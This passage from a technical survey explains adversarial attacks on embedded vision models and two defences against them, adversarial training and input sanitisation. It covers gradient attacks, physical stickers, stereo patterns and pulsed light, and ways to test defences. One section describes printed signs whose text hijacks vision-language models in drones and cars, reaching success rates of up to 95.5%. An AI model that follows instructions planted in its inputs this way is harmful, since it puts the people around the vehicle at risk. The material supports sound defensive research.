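# Adversarial training and input sanitisation as defences for embedded perception models

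## What embedded perception models are and how small input changes mislead them

An embedded perception model is a small neural network that turns sensor readings into labels, such as "person" or "no person" for a video doorbell. It runs on a chip inside the car, drone, camera or other device rather than on a remote server. In *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment*, Le, Le and Vo (2026) give four reasons for running the model on the device: the answer comes after a short and predictable delay, the device works without a connection, the owner does not pay to upload continuous video, and private images stay on the device.

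Embedded perception models can be accurate on ordinary images and still fail on an image that someone has altered to mislead them, even when the change is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Engineers can protect a device in two main ways. Adversarial training trains the network on adversarial examples, while input sanitisation filters, rebuilds, masks or rejects inputs before the network classifies them.

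### From sensor to decision

In a camera, a lens focuses light onto a grid of photodiodes, and a converter turns their signal into numbers. This produces the RAW image, in which each pixel usually holds only one colour. An image signal processor (ISP) then fills in the missing colours (demosaicking) and corrects colour and tone. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) describes this sequence. ISPs are fast, and *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) cites one that processes up to 100 12-megapixel frames a second on less than a watt.

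Software next shrinks the frame to the size the network expects, which is often very small. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard test suite for the smallest devices, which includes a person detector that takes 96×96-pixel images and an object classifier that takes 32×32-pixel images. With three colour values per pixel, the two networks receive 27,648 and 3,072 numbers for each image.

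Most attack research changes the finished RGB image and ignores the steps before it, which can overstate or understate an attack's effect. Phan and colleagues found that an image signal processor (ISP) can destroy an adversarial pattern, but can also amplify or introduce one. They built perturbations meant to fool a classifier only behind a particular ISP, and reached a 92% fooling rate against that ISP. *Adversarial RAW* studies attacks through resizing, in which an attacker prepares an image that looks like one thing at full size and another once the device has shrunk it.

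The network usually works in 8-bit integers, a practice called quantisation. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) introduced a scheme that carries out the whole computation in integers, which suits chips with slow floating-point arithmetic or none. Some developers account for the later rounding during training. Others convert the network after training, as *David and Goliath* (2024), a study of attacks and defences on quantised networks, does throughout. The network outputs one score per class. The device takes the class with the highest score, and other software turns that label into an action, such as ringing a bell, applying the brakes or opening a gate.

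### What the hardware allows

Le and colleagues sort the hardware into three tiers. Boards such as NVIDIA's Jetson draw 5 to 25 watts and run a full operating system. Chips that combine a processor with a neural accelerator draw tens of milliwatts. Microcontrollers, which are single-chip computers without an accelerator, draw a few milliwatts. The power limit for "tiny" machine learning is a matter of convention. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning*, set it at 1 milliwatt, while MLCommons, the industry body that runs the MLPerf Tiny suite, refers to inference on less than 50 milliwatts.

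Memory is the tightest limit on a microcontroller. Flash memory holds the weights, and a much faster working memory (SRAM) holds the intermediate results. The STM32F746, a common microcontroller, has 320 KB of SRAM, while the phone that Le and colleagues compare it with has 4 GB of memory. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, needs 1.7 MB of working memory even in 8-bit form, more than five times what the microcontroller has.

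Networks designed for embedded chips can fit in their limited memory. *MCUNet* (2020) introduced a method for designing the network and its execution code together, and *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) reports that a later version achieves 71.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a test with a thousand categories, within 512 KB of SRAM and 2 MB of flash. A smaller version reaches 64.9% on a chip with 1 MB of flash, but it fills 1,010 KB of that flash, leaving no room for a defence that needs a second network.

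Processing time is also limited on the larger boards. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. In the benchmarks that Le and colleagues collected, ResNet-50, a mid-sized standard network, takes 28.5 milliseconds on a Jetson Nano. If the steps run one after another, that leaves less than 5 milliseconds for the ISP, the resizing and any filter. MobileNetV2 takes 12.1 milliseconds, which leaves about 21 for those steps.

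Developers usually replace a deployed model over the air because reaching each device by hand is laborious, but *TinyML Security* (2024) warns that many of the update systems in use lack basic protections. An implementation of SUIT, the internet standard for secure updates, takes about 55 KB of storage, including its network and cryptographic code. A device can also run out of energy before an update finishes. For devices that run on a small energy store, *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (2026) compares two update methods on LeNet-5, a very small network. After a loss of power, one method needs about 2.5 millijoules to resume and the other about 67.5. Engineers therefore cannot count on patching a weak defence quickly once the devices are in the field.

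### Terms for measuring an attack

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, here a list of n pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network is on input x when the correct label is y and the weights are θ. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is close to 0 for a confident correct answer and about 4.6 when the correct class gets a probability of 1%. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker uses ∇ₓL to change the pixels in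 a way that raises it.

Let δ be the perturbation, the list of changes to the n values. Two norms measure its size:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

The perturbation budget ε is the size of the largest change the attacker may make to the input, measured in a stated norm. With ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, each value may change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 budget limits the total change instead, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Changing all 3,072 values of a small image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, so a budget can't be interpreted without knowing its norm.

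Real attackers do not keep to such budgets, especially when they alter a physical object in front of the camera. For this reason, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded setting highly limited in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They still use it because it is exactly defined and because a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, although success within it is much weaker evidence of success under those conditions.

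Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test inputs that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack alters them within a stated budget.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first showed the problem in deep networks and gave adversarial examples their name. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to search for the smallest change, in ℓ2 norm, that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled one series of slightly altered photographs "ostrich".

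Random noise reduces accuracy far less than perturbations designed to fool a model. On handwritten digits, designed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hard to read, still left about half of them correctly classified. Images made to fool one digit classifier also fooled others between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. An attacker may therefore be able to fool a device's model by working on a different one.

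Biggio, Corona and colleagues had already used gradient attacks against several widely used types of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which first appeared in 2013.

### Why many small changes make a large one

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small input changes can mislead even a purely linear model if its input has enough dimensions. Researchers had first guessed that this weakness came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

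Take a detector that multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and reports "person" when the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. To lower the total, the attacker darkens each value with a positive weight by ε and brightens each value with a negative weight by ε. Every change then pushes the same way, and the total shifts by

ε × (average size of a weight) × (number of inputs).

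With ε = 8/255 and 3,072 inputs, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. With 27,648 inputs it is about 8.7, even though no pixel value changes by more than in the smaller image. If the detector's total for an image is 2, the attack lowers it to about 1 in the first case, and the detector still reports a person. In the second case the total falls to about −6.7, and the detector misses the person.

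Random noise fails because its changes mostly cancel out. If each value independently moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, to about 0.017 and 0.052 here.

The comparison holds the weights and the margin fixed, but a model trained with more inputs may end up with smaller weights or wider margins, so resolution alone does not determine how fragile a detector is. The basic effect is real, though. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and this attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a large perturbation, ε = 0.25, which they justified by noting that the digits are nearly pure black and white. On photographs, they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with a much smaller perturbation, about as big as the last bit of an 8-bit image.

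Researchers dispute how far the linear explanation applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, whereas they would lie on the same piece if the explanation held literally. The path between them was also less linear than a path in a random direction. The linear sum is best treated as a reason why small changes can be enough to mislead a network, not as a description of how a deep network behaves between the two images.

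### Two standard attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the network once forwards to get the loss and once backwards to get the gradient. The attacker then keeps only the gradient's sign at each pixel value, which shows whether to raise or lower that value, and discards its size. Multiplying the sign by ε changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, which is the best possible choice under an ℓ∞ limit if the loss is linear. Finally, the attacker clips the altered image to the valid brightness range.

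On a deep network the gradient at the original image is only a local guide, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The attack starts at the original image or, more often, at a random point within the budget. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image xₜ and moves every value by the step size α. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a value that starts at its original level reaches the limit after four steps in one direction, and later steps can move it back if the gradient changes sign. To target a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that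 label and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it.

Ten steps of PGD take about ten times as much computation as FGSM. The attacker runs them on their own computer, so the device's limited computing power offers no protection. To see whether PGD was missing much stronger perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. This leaves open whether a stronger perturbation exists within the budget.

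### The two defences

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly runs an attack such as PGD against the network's current weights, then updates the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but their search was too slow for regular use. FGSM was fast enough to generate new examples as the weights changed. All the extra work takes place before the device ships, so the finished network can be as small and fast as an ordinary one, which makes the method very attractive for chips with no memory to spare. However, the developer must choose a perturbation budget and a norm in advance, and changing either later means retraining the network and updating every device.

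Input sanitisation changes the image rather than the model's weights. The simplest filters round off brightness values or smooth neighbouring pixels, as in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), and are intended to remove the perturbation while preserving the object. More elaborate filters rebuild the image. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) converts the RGB image into an estimate of the camera's RAW data, then turns that estimate back into an RGB image with a learned image signal processor. Training the converter requires no adversarial images. An engineer can put a module like this in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier, but the module uses time, memory and energy on every frame, whether or not anyone is attacking.

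## Stating what an attacker of a deployed device can do

Both defences depend on assumptions about the attacker. Security engineers state these assumptions in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues count the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, no experiment can disprove a claim of robustness.

### The parts of a threat model

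*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the usual definitions of an attacker's goal. If C(x′) is the model's label for the altered input x′ and y is the correct label, an untargeted attack succeeds when C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only when C(x′) = y*, a wrong label that the attacker chose. For a deployed device, a statement of the goal should also include the action that follows from the label, such as a car driving through a junction without stopping.

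**Access.** An attacker may be able to reach the device at several points:

- The sensor bus is the wiring that carries the image to the processor. Anyone who can write to it controls every pixel and can replace the whole picture.
- The lens can carry a small dotted sticker, as in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which changes every image without touching the object in view.
- An object in the scene can carry a printed pattern or a false sign.
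- A lamp or projector can change the light that reaches the camera.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires a credible threat model to assume, at minimum, that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can query the model.

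Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that attackers' first attempts seldom worked, even with full knowledge of the system. The number of queries an attacker can make therefore matters, and the paper suggests that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. This limit suits an online service better than a camera, since an attacker can buy the same camera and query it at home, perhaps often enough to train a copy of its model.

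If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that this gives the defender a large advantage. Device makers usually lack this advantage because they ship the model before the attacker chooses a method, and they can be slow to update it.

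**The allowed inputs.** The earlier entries determine which altered inputs the defence must handle. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five cases:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation:* the attacker starts from a given input and makes a change that no person can detect.
- *Content-preserving perturbation:* the change may be obvious, but the content must survive. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the video heavily, as long as viewers can still follow the fight.
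- *Non-suspicious input:* the attacker may present anything that looks genuine, such as a disguise that gets past a guard.
- *Content-constrained input:* the attacker may build the input from scratch, but it must carry a payload, as spam must carry its advertisement.
- *Unconstrained input:* anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face.

A small pixel budget is an approximation of the first case only.

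### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) describes the best-known physical attack, which targeted a stop sign. The attacker could touch the sign but not the car, knew the classifier's weights, and wanted the classifier to read the sign as "Speed Limit 45".

A printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the researchers optimised one perturbation δ over many photographs xᵢ of the sign. They minimised

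λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + average over i of L(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y*)

The mask M confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign, and Tᵢ shifts and rotates it to match each photograph. The last term is the loss for the attacker's label y*, so lowering it pushes the classifier towards that label. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The first term discourages large changes but sets no upper limit on them.

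In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. One set of black and white stickers produced the target label in all 15, although sometimes narrowly. From 5 feet and 15 degrees, for example, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 39% and "Stop" 30%. Another set, shaped like graffiti, worked in 10 of the 15. For the road test, the researchers filmed from a car that approached the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame, and the first set succeeded in 84.8% of them.

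In the test, the researchers cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign before it can read it. When they cropped less precisely, the targeted success rate fell to about 70%. *Adversarial camera stickers* cites another group's finding that the stickers did not fool the leading object detectors, which find and label objects in a whole scene. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method fooled one of them, YOLO.

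A budget of 8/255 per pixel value does not describe this attack, because a black sticker on a white letter changes the pixels it covers by almost the full brightness range. A noise filter is also a poor match, because the stickers are large, solid shapes, and smoothing that erased them would also damage the lettering. Filters that look for a suspicious region are a separate kind of defence.

### The same attacks on cars that people can buy

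*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such results hold more widely. They borrowed or rented four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling US brands.

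The team reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign, including one by Eykholt and colleagues. They could not see inside the cars' software, so they computed the stickers using two public detectors and hoped the effect would transfer to the cars. They drove each car at 5 mph past stop signs or signs for a 25 mph speed limit, on an empty rooftop car park in bright afternoon sun. They tested each of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and public detector three times.

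The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the average in the original papers was 51.6% for attacks on models that the attacker could not see. The method with the best original figure, 89.8%, did not work on any of the cars. The pattern across all 30 combinations is much stronger evidence than the result for any one of them, since three runs are too few to be conclusive. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight.

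Wang and colleagues think one major reason is memory. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. In such a car, a sticker that hides the sign in most frames fails if the car reads the sign correctly even once.

The effect is easy to calculate. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in stretch j. Then

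P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, it hides a sign through all five about 3% of the time and makes a false one appear in at least one about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues used a version of this formula to recalculate the white-box results for the stop-sign stickers. The average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but the estimated chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach was 6.6%. These figures are estimates because the formula treats the stretches as independent, and neighbouring frames are not.

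Memory can't fully explain the results, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car fooled by the stickers had it. The cars' unknown models probably differed from the public detectors in ways that affected the results, and the team had to rebuild all three methods because their inventors had not released the code. The low speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with a little over 2 seconds at 30 mph, so it has many more chances to read the sign.

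The road tests covered only hidden signs. For one of the three methods, Wang and colleagues estimated from tests on public models that a black-box attack would succeed 12.4% of the time when hiding a sign and 64.2% of the time when using a false sign. A developer who takes the 6.67% figure as general reassurance would overlook the false-sign attack, which may be easier.

### Attacks through depth, light and language

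Three recent lines of work target parts of the system that a classifier's robust accuracy does not measure.

**Repeating patterns and stereo depth.** A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted, and a larger shift means a nearer object:

depth = (focal length in pixels × distance between the lenses) / shift in pixels

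A repeating pattern makes the matching ambiguous because each stripe looks like its neighbours. Suppose the numerator of the formula is 84 and the true shift is 12 pixels, which puts the object 7 metres away. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels match about as well, giving distances of 10.5 and 5.25 metres respectively.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to control the system's depth estimates. They made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving system. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026).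 Striped fences can cause the same error with no attacker present.

Repetition alone may not be enough to cause a depth error. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a simple repeated patch at 7 metres gave a reading of 7.1 metres, which is practically correct. Repetition creates several plausible matches, but something must still make the software choose a wrong one. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute their control over the result to how stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate the two images.

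In this attack, the camera accurately records a real pattern and the error arises later, during stereo matching, so a pixel budget does not describe it. A filter has no noise to remove, and blurring the stripes away would also blur the texture that the matching needs. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that leading defences did not work. They propose checking the similarity scores of candidate matches and suppressing depths that look inconsistent.

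**Pulsed light and HDR cameras.** Many cameras use temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures of different lengths so that both bright and dark areas stay visible. It relies on the light staying steady between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, aimed a pulsing light at eight cameras so that some exposures caught more of it than others. The attacker doesn't need access to the camera or knowledge of how it merges the exposures.

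Adding light often made the merged picture darker. Extreme darkening affected 50.0% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a Wyze security camera, compared with a steady light. The pulses also triggered the Wyze camera's low-visibility response in all 10 trials, while steady light and randomly timed flashes never did. On a parked car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, 23.0% of frames darkened severely around a traffic cone. The attack needs a clear line of sight and works best at close range, in dim surroundings and with accurate aim. Domeke and colleagues did not test it on a moving car.

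This damage happens before the finished image exists, so a budget measured from a clean finished image does not capture the attacker's real limits, such as the lamp's power and distance. A filter that receives a nearly black frame cannot recover an object that the merging step has lost. Domeke and colleagues instead discarded inconsistent exposures before merging. In a night-time test with three exposures, their method caught the corrupted one in all 756 cases, rejected no clean ones, and cut the median brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. But they ran it in their own reconstruction software, and a device maker who buys a closed image signal processor may be unable to add it.

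Some robots and drones pass camera images to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes out a decision. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who places signs with written instructions in view of such systems. The attacker cannot touch the vehicle or see the model's weights, but knows the model's task and standing instructions and can query it beforehand.

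Whether a sign worked depended on its appearance as well as its wording. The driving system DriveLM ignored a sign reading "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, then obeyed the same word in different colours. Burbano and colleagues therefore searched for effective wording and appearance together, using many images so that one sign would work in new scenes. The signs succeeded up to 81.8% of the time on DriveLM and up to 95.5% on CloudTrack, which drones use to track objects. With printed signs and a real robotic vehicle, the rate was at least 87%. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes a drone that was looking for a police car and followed a civilian car marked "POLICE SANTA CRUZ".

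The text has to be legible, so a threat model that limits visible change would exclude the attack, and any noise filter that keeps real road signs readable will keep the attacker's signs readable too. A filter could look for text and check whether it is legitimate, but it would have to judge what the words mean. Burbano and colleagues note that the attack is impossible against simpler perception networks because they cannot follow instructions. The attack therefore belongs in the threat model for a drone that sends its images to a vision-language model, but not in the one for a person detector on a microcontroller.

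### Whether small pixel budgets matter for cameras

Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on small perturbation budgets has little to do with security. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and found none. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works in any weather. The usual norms also measure visibility badly, since moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but is a large change under any of them.

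Gilmer and colleagues supported this with an experiment on handwritten digits. The strongest defence of the time, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, had withstood many attacks within its ℓ∞ budget. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving each digit readable, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried a cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which usually took about six attempts to cause an error.

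Gilmer and colleagues warn that a defence that lowers accuracy on clean inputs creates mistakes that an attacker can exploit without altering anything. Evtimov and colleagues reached a similar view from work on deployed systems, where most relevant attackers could not make small pixel changes and had no reason to limit themselves to them.

Defenders of small budgets make the narrower claim that a robust model should at least give the same answer when no pixel value has changed by more than a few brightness steps. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) concedes that "imperceptible" has no exact definition, but holds that any reasonable definition would include small ℓ∞ changes. Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, argued in his own notes to it that errors matter more to security when an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them between models,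 and that ordinary test accuracy does not measure this. He also defended work on small perturbations as basic research that might help security later.

The two positions are compatible if developers use the test only to identify fragile models and compare models, and do not present a good result as evidence of protection against stickers, patterns or light. The budget also does not describe the abilities of an attacker who controls the sensor bus, because that attacker can replace the entire image. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on small changes also helps against other kinds of change.

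### A threat model for a traffic-sign camera

The example below is for a forward-facing camera that reads stop and speed-limit signs and shows them to the driver. It uses the same distances and speeds that Wang and colleagues used in their estimates. It assumes the attacker knows the model's weights. This is stricter than their road test, but a defence should not depend on the model staying secret when anyone can buy the car.

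| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | The driver misses a stop sign or follows a false speed limit |
| Attacker's goal | Hide a real sign for a whole approach, or make a false sign appear once |
| Access | The face of the sign, the roadside, and light aimed at the camera from outside the car |
| No access | The sensor bus, the lens, the windscreen and the update system |
| Knowledge | The architecture, weights, training method and any filter in use |
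| Queries | Unlimited on a car the attacker owns, none on the victim's car |
| Order of moves | The maker ships first and the attacker adapts; assume no update for months |
| Allowed inputs for hiding | Any printable pattern on the sign's face that leaves it readable to a person |
| Allowed inputs for a false sign | Any printed poster the size of a road sign |
| Allowed light | Steady or pulsed, by day and at night, if the camera merges several exposures |
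| Viewing conditions | 0 to 30 metres, 25 to 35 mph, and the angles of a normal approach |
| Pixel budget | None; report robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 separately, as a minimum check |
| Attack succeeds if | The display omits the real sign when the driver needs it, or shows a false one at any point |
| Test size | At least 30 passes per attack; no successes in 30 puts the true rate below about 10%, with 95% confidence |
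| Left to other safeguards | Missing, fallen or covered signs, which the car must handle anyway |

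## Testing a defence against attackers who know it

The threat model for the traffic-sign camera assumes that the attacker knows the network's weights and any filter in front of it, so the tester needs the same knowledge. The developers must finish the defence and fix every setting before the tester designs an attack against that exact version. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. If the developers change the defence to stop the attack, the old result no longer applies and the tester has to start again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final adaptive attack to testing an ordinary classifier on images that were not used to train it.

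A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. A single successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, even if many others have failed. Random testing can miss rare failures that an attacker would search for directly. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random inputs, so a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

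Developers may keep a small secret from the tester, such as random numbers newly drawn for each image, if they can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A filter setting stored in every camera's firmware fails both conditions, because an attacker can read it from one camera and the maker has to update all of them to change it.

### How gradient masking hides a weakness

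Some defences spoil the gradients that PGD uses to find adversarial examples but leave the examples in place, an effect called gradient masking. PGD then fails and the tester records a high robust accuracy, but an attacker who searches in another way still succeeds.

*Obfuscated Gradients* describes three ways in which the design of a defence can cause this:

- *Shattered gradients:* a step such as rounding has no useful derivative, or numerical errors make the derivative wrong.
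- *Stochastic gradients:* the defence makes random choices, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients:* the defence chains so many computations together that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

Masking can also arise by accident, even just because a network's logits are large. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit 200 higher than the other. The softmax probability of the wrong class is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, which a 32-bit number stores as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so PGD cannot use it to find an attack. Dividing both logits by 100 leaves the predicted label unchanged but cuts the gap to 2, which raises the wrong class's probability to about 12% and makes the gradient usable again.

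Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published model. An improved form of PGD with the cross-entropy loss left the model's accuracy at 79.67%, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. A wider set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The model's developers had reported 43.17%, so they were not misled, but a tester who ran only the first attack would have overestimated the model's robustness.

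### Attacking through a filter: BPDA

A device with an input filter g and a classifier f computes f(g(x)) for an image x. Suppose the filter rounds each pixel value to the nearest of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the rounded result, so the filter's slope is zero nearly everywhere. The chain rule multiplies the classifier's gradient by that slope, so the attacker gets a gradient of zero for every pixel value.

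*Obfuscated Gradients* introduced a way round this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). A filter that preserves the object returns an image close to the original, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend that its slope is 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

At each step, the attacker runs the image forwards through the real filter and network, then computes the gradient with respect to the filtered image. The attacker uses this gradient to take a normal PGD step on the unfiltered image, as if the filter were not there. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more of them. The test is still fair because every forward run uses the complete defence.

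For a component that changes its input more drastically, the attacker substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. The attacker uses this function only in the backward pass, because using it in both passes made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

BPDA can greatly reduce a defence's measured robustness, as it did for thermometer encoding. This encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. At ε = 0.031, about 8/255, its developers reported a robust accuracy of 50% for the encoding alone and 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. BPDA lowered these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding had a robust accuracy of 47%, so adding the encoding made the model weaker. The developers had trained the combined model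 on examples from an attack that the encoding impeded, and it never learned to resist a stronger one.

### Attacking a random defence: EOT

Some defences choose a random crop, add random noise or switch off random parts of the network. An attack built for one random choice may fail on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that works on average. If t is a random transformation, then

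∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) × [∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₙ(x))]

The attacker draws n transformations, computes a gradient for each, and uses the average for one PGD step. If the gradient for one pixel value is normally distributed with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 3, a single draw has the right sign about 63% of the time. The average of 20 draws has the right sign about 93% of the time but requires 20 times as many gradient computations.

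The original tests of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside a network, used a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each one reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Attackers combine expectation over transformation (EOT) with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against defences that are both random and non-differentiable.

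Neither tool helps if the attack optimises the wrong objective. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* with a detector called The Odds are Odd, which adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits change in an unusual way. The detector's developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255, and PGD with EOT did little better against it.

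Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD makes a network far more confident in the wrong label than it is on ordinary images, which gives the attack away. They instead chose an ordinary image xₜ from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z is the list of logits. The altered image then produced scores like those of a real image of the wrong class. The detector caught at most 17% of these attacks, and none once Tramèr and colleagues added EOT to the new objective. It was by then rejecting ordinary images more often than adversarial ones.

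### AutoAttack as a minimum test

An adaptive attack takes skill, and its result depends on settings such as the step size. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run in the same way, so they combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points during a run of 100 steps. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
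2. **APGD with a targeted DLR loss** runs the same search towards nine wrong labels in turn, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again towards nine wrong labels.
4. **Square Attack** is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

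DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. In its basic form,

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

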